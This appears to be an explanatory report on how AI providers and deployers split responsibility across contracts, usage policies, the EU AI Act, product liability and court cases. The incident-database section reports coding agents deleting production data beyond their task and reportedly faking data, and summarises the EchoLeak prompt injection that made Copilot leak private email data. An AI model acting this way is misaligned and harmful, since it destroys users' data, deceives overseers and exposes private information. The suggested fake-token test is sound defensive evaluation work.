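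A month before the update, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had warned that the name was risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without notice. The safer choice is a pinned version, a model name that always refers to the same saved copy. The plain name gpt-4o still pointed to a copy from August 2024, according to a post quoted in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Deployers using that copy probably missed the April update. OpenAI still offers chat-latest, a name whose underlying model changes. When it updated that model on October 7, 2026, OpenAI recommended its GPT-6 models for production use.

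Pinning a model version lets a deployer decide when to change models, test the new one first and go back if it fails. Investigators can also rerun an old conversation on the same model. But a pinned model keeps its faults, and the deployer misses the provider's later improvements until it moves to a newer version. The provider's safety classifiers can also change while the model is pinned.

Pinned versions are also eventually retired. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Many projects in Singapore's testing pilot took two to four weeks, so 60 days is enough for most deployers to test a replacement if they start promptly, but it may not be enough to fix every problem they find. Anthropic advises customers to begin testing well before the retirement date.

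### What incident databases can show

Public databases of cases like these, collected from news articles and voluntary reports, are useful for learning what can go wrong. In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, a coding agent could destroy production data that its task didn't require it to touch. A deployer can turn that pattern into a test by leaving a fake token that appears to grant broad access in an unrelated file and checking whether its agent tries to use it.

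The details in incident database entries are less dependable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) reports "permanent data loss", although Lemkin's rollback had worked. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated. A press report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Anyone who wants to learn from a case should look for accounts by the people involved.

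Ezell and colleagues add that these databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information needed to identify causes. They give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Public advisories describe the attack, but not whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft may know, but outsiders can't check its analysis.

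The databases can't provide failure rates because they count only reported failures. A rate also requires the number of uses and the share of failures that anyone reported:

failure rate = reported failures / (share of failures reported × number of uses)

Suppose a database has 12 entries for one product and three for another. If the first product had 100 million sessions and the second had one million, the second failed 25 times as often per session, assuming that people reported the same share of failures for both. That is doubtful because dramatic failures attract far more attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while a customer who loses $80 on a kettle will probably complain only to the shop.

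## How do providers and deployers divide the work in contracts and in practice?

If a shop's AI assistant quotes an old returns policy and a customer loses $80, the shop can't expect its model provider to cover the loss. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern businesses that build on Claude, the deployer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its use and whether a person should review them first. It must also warn users to check factual statements before relying on them. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the deployer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate.

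A customer who followed such a warning would have found the correct limit on the shop's website, but people usually ask an assistant to avoid looking up the answer themselves.

### Who pays for a failure

Both companies supply their models "as is", although OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation. That warranty would help a deployer if a documented feature stopped working, but probably not if someone misled the assistant with a false story about a broken kettle.

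Both companies also limit their ordinary liability to what the deployer paid them in the previous 12 months. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Suppose a fault in a new model version causes 10,000 shops to overpay refunds by $40,000 each, and each shop pays its provider $6,000 a year. The shops lose $400 million in total, but the caps limit the provider's liability to $60 million. To recover even that, the shops would have to show that the provider had broken a promise. Anthropic's terms also require arbitration and rule out class actions as far as the law allows, so each shop would have to pursue its own claim for at most $6,000, which many wouldn't think worth the trouble.

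A cap tied to fees also shrinks as models get cheaper, even if the assistant handles as much money as before.

Some kind of cap on the provider's liability is arguably fair. The shop decides how large a refund its assistant can pay, and the provider charges the same for a conversation about kettles as for one about jewellery. If the provider covered every loss, it would have to set its prices for the riskiest products, and customers whose tools suggest blog titles would subsidise those whose tools move money. The argument for a cap is much weaker when the provider introduced the fault, because the shops did nothing to cause it.

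The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and losses when a third party sues. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify deployers against claims that the providers' services infringe intellectual property. Neither offers the same protection if an assistant gives dangerous medical advice or leaks an address. OpenAI extends its indemnity to the model's outputs, but according to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a deployer loses that cover if it disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filtering or safety features. This gives deployers a financial reason to keep some guardrails on, but only to protect themselves against copyright and similar claims.

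Deployers give indemnities in return. Under OpenAI's agreement, the deployer covers claims related to its own application, so if a shopper sued OpenAI over the shop's assistant, the shop could have to pay OpenAI's lawyers. Under Anthropic's, the deployer covers claims related to its inputs and data, or to breaches of Anthropic's usage rules. Neither contract's liability cap applies to indemnities, so a small shop could owe its provider far more than the provider could owe it for a faulty model.

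Providers can build extensive safeguards without accepting liability when those safeguards fail. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's always-on agents, which each have a protected workspace and go through a separate check before acting. OpenAI still makes users responsible for the agents' actions and for supervising them.

### Extra duties for high-risk uses

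Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for deployers whose products affect someone's health, finances, legal rights, housing or job. A qualified person with the authority to change high-risk recommendations must review each one before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must know that AI was involved.

Under these rules, a health chatbot can explain how a drug works without review, because the policy exempts general information. If it interprets one user's symptoms to suggest a diagnosis, a qualified person has to approve the answer first. Reviewing 1,000 such answers a month at three minutes each would take 50 hours of a clinician's time, and users would no longer get an instant reply. OpenAI's terms are simpler and state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

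Anthropic relaxes the review rule for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. For example, a travel insurer's assistant can pay a claim in full without human review, where the law allows, but a person must check a decision to pay only half. This uses reviewers' time sensibly if the main worry is harm to the claimant. It doesn't protect the insurer from fraud, so the insurer would need its own checks on full payments.

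Refunds are not on Anthropic's list of high-risk areas. The shop must still tell customers, at the start of a chat or in the interface, that they are dealing with AI, and it is responsible for whatever its agent does through its tools. Anthropic is stricter about agents that control dangerous equipment, where limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or a controller independent of the model. A refund cap inside the payment system follows the same principle, but the policy doesn't require one.

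These rules probably cover more products than they used to. In its 2025 update, Anthropic said the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and it names the screening and ranking of job candidates. A company that sells candidate rankings to employers could once have argued that it was exempt, but would now struggle to do so. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the new version on October 8, five weeks before it took effect on November 12. That would have left little time for a company that had to recruit qualified reviewers.

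Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic monitors use of its models for violations, but a doctor reviews an answer after it has left Anthropic's systems. The company can ask a deployer how it uses the service, but otherwise it mostly has to trust that the review took place.

### Notice of changes

A deployer can't retest its assistant after a change it doesn't know about. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and 30 days' notice of most changes to its commercial terms, but the main text of those terms doesn't require it to tell deployers when it retrains a classifier.

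OpenAI promises to email deployers if an update "materially reduces" what its services can do. The deployer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, on 30 days' notice. It is unclear whether extra refusals would count as a material reduction. If a retuned filter blocked another 2% of the 50,000 questions a health app receives each month, the app would turn away 1,000 more questions a month, but the provider might regard the change as minor. Five business days is too short for a full round of testing, so a deployer that wants to use this right should have a small set of tests ready to run.

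The terms are harsher if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures. The deployer again has five business days to end the contract, but the period starts when OpenAI makes the update, so a deployer that learns of the change two weeks later is too late to use this right.

Providers can also cut off service, for example to stop an attack or because they believe the deployer has broken the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise reasonable efforts to give notice. OpenAI also promises to try to limit the scope of a suspension during a security emergency, while Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending a customer. A shop that depends on its assistant should therefore keep a way to handle refunds by hand.

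A customer that ends its contract can lose evidence. OpenAI deletes a departing customer's content within 30 days, with exceptions for abusive material and legal duties, so a shop that leaves during an investigation should first ask for anything it needs. Anthropic must destroy a customer's confidential information on request, apart from legally required records and automatic backups. It also can't simply share one shop's chats with another that suffered the same attack, because the contract treats them as confidential, though it could warn the second shop in general terms.

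### Who has taken on what

The table below sorts the work by how firmly each party has committed to it. "Promised" means a contract or usage policy requires the work, "practice" means the company does it without owing it to the deployer, and "recommended" means it is only advice. The provider and deployer columns come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms and policies. The cloud column comes from Microsoft's published guidance, which divides the security of AI products between Microsoft and its customers.

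| Work | Model provider | Cloud platform | Deployer | Taken on by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Practice: tests the model and publishes results | No stated commitment to test a customer's application | Promised: judges whether outputs suit the use | Checking that deployers have tested |
| Guardrails | Practice: runs classifiers and other safeguards | Practice: builds safety systems into hosted services | Promised: human review for high-risk uses under Anthropic's policy. Recommended: moderation tools and filters | Routine notice when safeguards change |
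| Monitoring | Practice: looks for breaches of its usage policy | Practice: offers audit logs | Recommended: switches the logs on | An express duty to look for errors that break no policy |
| Incident response | Promised: reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension | Recommended to customers: planning for response and recovery | Promised: reports a compromised account | Telling deployers about model faults, and telling customers who lost money |

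The last column shows gaps in the contracts, some of which a statute may fill. A careful deployer will also do much of this work even if the contract doesn't require it. Deployers have promised to judge the model's outputs, but the provider could reduce most of its safety work without breaking its contract. The provider still has strong reasons to continue that work, including its reputation and its own legal duties.

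Of the tasks in the table, monitoring is the most likely to cause trouble for an ordinary shop, because a chatbot that quotes an outdated returns policy breaks no usage rule. The shop's promise to judge outputs before using them arguably covers the problem, but nobody can read every answer before a chatbot sends it, and neither contract says what a deployer should do instead.

### Three ways to run a model

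The division also depends on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, the deployer buys access from the company that trained the model, as the shop has done so far. The provider hosts the model, runs its safeguards and can change them.

Many companies instead use a model through a cloud platform. Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Responsibility for each layer depends on what the customer buys. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft does most of the work, and the customer mainly manages its data and its staff's access and training. With a hosted model, the customer also has to design and protect its own application. In both cases, Microsoft includes a safety system to guard against harmful inputs and outputs.

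This is a cloud company's statement of its own position, and it is mostly about security. Microsoft discusses malicious prompts, hateful content and access to data, but not whether an assistant gives customers correct information. It also recommends that companies start with finished products and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. That advice suits Microsoft commercially, because it sells Copilot, but it is still good for a firm with no security staff, provided the finished product can do the job.

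Anthropic's usage policy still applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic contracted directly with the customer, Google hosted and managed the environment, and the customer had to secure its own Google account. Investigating a wrong refund under such an arrangement could require records from all three companies. Filters may also differ between platforms, so a deployer that moves to the same model on another platform should repeat its tests.

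Resellers can add another party between the model provider and the user. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that, from November 20, services need OpenAI's approval to let other people use its models directly. This requirement does not cover apps that only use a model in their own features. The rule should help OpenAI trace misuse, because it will know which services stand between it and the people using its models.

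A deployer can also download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it on its own or rented computers. The closest case in Microsoft's scheme is a customer that brings its own model to rented infrastructure. The cloud company supplies the machines, and the customer secures the model, the data and the application.

When a deployer runs the model itself, nobody else can suddenly retrain its classifiers or retire the model version it tested. A hospital that needs the same behaviour for several years might value this stability a great deal. The deployer can also add activation probes and keep conversations for as long as its obligations allow.

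But the deployer also loses the provider's live safeguards and the provider's view of attacks across many customers. If someone discovers a prompt that defeats the model, no outside company can block it on the deployer's behalf. The deployer has to hear about the problem, write a fix and test it. A small company would usually be worse off this way, even if the model were free and scored as well as a hosted one. An organisation with its own security team could reasonably choose to run the model itself.

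### What deployers do

Contracts assign the work but don't show whether anyone does it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth case studies, found that companies tended to keep their agents simple and closely supervised. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, 70% of teams used ready-made models without training them further, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate results.

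These findings are partly encouraging. An agent that stops after ten steps has fewer chances to compound a mistake, and a team that leaves the model's weights unchanged avoids the risk that fine-tuning will weaken its refusals. Heavy reliance on human evaluation is harder to interpret, because a team that evaluates by hand can seldom repeat a large test after every update. The survey may also make the industry look more careful than it is, because people who have thought little about testing are less likely to respond.

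The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 agent products, using public information and correspondence with their developers, and found that most developers disclosed little about safety or evaluation. The index measures what companies publish, so a company could test thoroughly and still look bad. But a shop that buys a finished agent has promised to judge whether the product suits its use, and without those disclosures it has almost nothing to judge by except its own tests.

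### Does responsibility fall between the companies?

Some researchers think this way of dividing the work causes harm. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that many companies now produce an automated system's results together, but each can see only the part of the supply chain closest to it. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their power or outside their job, and that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with them.

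The contracts partly support this criticism. A deployer has to answer for a model's outputs, but the terms give it no right to inspect the training data or the questions behind the provider's safety results. OpenAI will share independent audit reports once a year on request, but they cover its security controls rather than the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes deeper scrutiny, announced in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site under agreed protocols. Deployers will benefit from whatever these assessors publish, but they can't send in their own.

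Providers can argue that only the deployer knows how people will use its product. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts both require customers to evaluate outputs for their own use case, and neither company could know whether a particular retailer would refund a kettle bought 29 days ago. Providers also do more than the contracts require. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) call responsible use "a shared priority" and point developers to moderation tools, and Anthropic has published the system prompt that greatly reduced harmful answers on claude.ai.

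The reply is convincing about returns policies, and training data would rarely help a shop with those anyway. But it doesn't explain why deployers should have to find out about changes to safeguards for themselves. If each task belongs with whoever has the information, the provider should announce those changes.

Providers have some reason to limit what they disclose. Attackers could learn from a detailed announcement which technique a new classifier blocks, and developers could train their models to pass published test questions. But a provider could still tell deployers, for example, that its medical filter changed on Tuesday and may block more questions about doses, without describing how the filter works. It could also share test details with business customers in confidence, as OpenAI already does with its security audits.

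## What does the law require of each side?

Most of the recent AI statutes regulate either the most capable models or sensitive uses such as hiring and therapy. A shop's refund assistant falls into neither category, so if it misinforms a customer, the shop's liability depends mainly on older law on consumer protection and negligent misrepresentation.

### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

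The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, uses "provider" more broadly than the contracts do. Its definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. A deployer, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

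OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore providers of general-purpose models. A retailer that builds an assistant on one of those models and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. If the retailer buys a finished assistant from a vendor and keeps the vendor's branding, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is only a deployer.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The others are in Annex III, a list of uses in fields that include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Arthur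 Cox, explains that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose is not on the list. Refunding kettles is not on the list. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification, so having a person approve each decision would not take a listed system off the list.

The retailer therefore has light duties. Since August 2, 2026, a company that provides a chatbot has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form software can read. For systems already on the market in August, the deadline for this was December 2, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The retailer must help its staff understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

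### If the shop starts ranking job applicants

Suppose the retailer writes a new system prompt and uses the same model to rank job applicants. Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. The retailer could therefore take on a provider's duties by editing a prompt, without training a model.

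The original provider must then cooperate by supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This is far more than the standard contracts offer. However, the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in its terms could be enough. If the shop built on a model rather than a finished system, another paragraph of the law requires the shop and the model provider to agree in writing on the information and access the shop needs to comply.

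The European Commission's *Article 9* would require the shop, as the provider of a high-risk system, to manage residual risk. The shop must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update the analysis with data from real use. It must first reduce risks through design, then add controls, and finally give deployers information and training, which is the same order as in ISO/IEC's guide. The residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

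Article 9 sets no numerical limit, so the provider makes that judgement first and has to defend it to the authorities. But the provider must choose its metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing. For example, if the shop decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified applicants and the test finds 3.8%, it cannot then raise the limit to 4%. Article 9 also does not cover purely financial harm, such as an unpaid $80 refund, even if the refund assistant were high-risk.

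If the shop had bought a ranking tool from a vendor under the vendor's name, it would have only a deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system;
- check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and authorities if it may present a risk;
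- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the vendor to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. For high-risk systems, this addresses the monitoring gap that the contracts leave.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking tool that discriminated against women could qualify. A deployer that finds an incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed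 the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. The shop can still switch the tool off, but it should not rewrite the tool's prompt before then.

### Dates that moved

Articles 9, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

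The duty to report incidents under Article 73 formally took effect on August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as RGPD's *Article 113* shows, so the reporting duty for high-risk systems probably has no practical effect until December 2027.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly. This could discourage vendors from improving old products, since an upgrade might trigger the full set of duties. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the related concept of substantial modification. The exemption may not last long for products that use a hosted model, because the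 provider will eventually retire the model version and the vendor will have to replace it.

A rule that took effect on December 2, 2026 bans AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems meant for other purposes if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The Omnibus lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. A provider that relied on refusal training alone might therefore have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate.

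### What model providers owe, and when fine-tuning counts

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under Article 53 since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the model's capabilities, limitations, acceptable uses and integration requirements. A retailer that builds its own assistant on such a model is entitled to this documentation. The Commission's description doesn't mention failure rates for particular harms or notice when a classifier is retuned, so the retailer would still have to discover many changes by testing.

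Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

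A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations instead, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 5,000 chats of 500 tokens (word fragments) each, and goes through them three times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

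6 × 10¹¹ × (5,000 × 500 × 3) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸

That is about 1/740,000 of the threshold. The few companies that cross it must document only their own changes and new training data.

Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding examples, which would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The threshold spares small firms much paperwork, but it also means these rules don't require them to retest. However, a shop that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it uses, because it has changed the model's purpose.

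### Software as a defective product

The AI Act is mostly about prevention, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets a person injured by a faulty product claim compensation. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence.

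The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, except for property or data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the customer who lost $80 on a kettle could not claim under it. A customer who inhaled toxic gas after the assistant told her to mix two cleaning products might have a claim. The company would probably argue that bad advice is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as information or as the output of a defective product.

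Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it sold the product. That defence no longer applies if the defect came from an update the manufacturer controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, if a manufacturer sells a safe health app in January and its March update makes the app give dangerous doses, it cannot escape liability by showing that the app was safe when sold.

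The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so an injured person might have a claim against both the retailer and the model provider. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. The 12-month fee caps in providers' terms would matter only when the companies decided how to split the compensation between themselves. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

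### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a customer service chatbot involved about C$800. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and applied for the refund within days, but Air Canada refused it.

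In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company would update it, but Air Canada still refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

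The airline also said Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms, but it had not given the tribunal the relevant part.

Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer, but it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statement accurate. The statement was misleading, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. In February 2024, Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

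A retailer whose assistant quotes an old returns policy is in almost exactly the same position. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show regular tests and a process for updating documents would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care. It would still struggle to make that argument if it had known the answer was wrong and left it in place.

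California has since barred one version of Air Canada's first defence. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Claims against model providers

Lawsuits against companies behind general-purpose chatbots have had mixed results. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge noted that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim and that Walters hadn't been harmed.

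The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also rejected a claim against a provider whose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the offer did not bind the company and found no fault that would make it liable. Customers have more reason to believe an airline's chatbot about that airline's refunds than users have to believe a general chatbot's promise of money.

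Suits over deaths have gone further. In 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app offers chatbots with invented personalities. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design and a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

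The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms by getting around safeguards and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product, so these cases may reveal little about a provider's liability when someone else builds its model into an application.

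### Frontier laws and use laws in the United States

California regulates the developers of the largest models separately from particular products. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Wrong refunds at one shop would not plausibly reach that scale. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

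SB 243, which took effect the same month, applies to operators of companion chatbots, regardless of who trained the model. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, refer users at risk to crisis services, and remind users they know are minors every three hours that they are talking to AI. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the refund assistant. In 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

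At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. A retailer has made no commitments under the Accord and gains no rights from it, but may benefit indirectly if an auditor finds a weakness in its provider's controls.

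### Singapore's rules for agents

Singapore's guidance fits a refund assistant much better. In January 2026, IMDA published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It recommends human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

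A retailer would face no penalty under the framework for ignoring this advice, but it would still be responsible under existing law for what its agent did. Voluntary guidance can also change faster than a statute, which helps while agents are developing so quickly.

### Who owes what for the refund assistant

Suppose a retailer in the EU has built its own assistant on a hosted model and launches it after December 9, 2026. The result depends on what goes wrong:

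| Failure | Retailer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes an old policy and a customer loses $80 | Probably owes the customer compensation under national contract or consumer law | Probably owes the customer nothing |
| It reads out another customer's address | Must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk | Must tell the retailer promptly if the breach happened in its own systems |
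| It pays a thief | Bears the loss unless it can recover the money | Owes little or nothing under its standard contract |
| Its advice injures a customer | May be liable as the maker of the product | May be liable as the maker of a defective component |
| It doesn't disclose that it is AI | Has broken the AI Act's transparency rule | Has no duty to disclose for the retailer's product |

The retailer also can't let its assistant override rights that customers already have. EU shoppers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, and sellers are responsible for faulty goods for at least two years. If a kettle arrives broken, the retailer must repair or replace it, or in some cases refund it, even if the assistant rejects the claim by correctly applying a 30-day returns policy.
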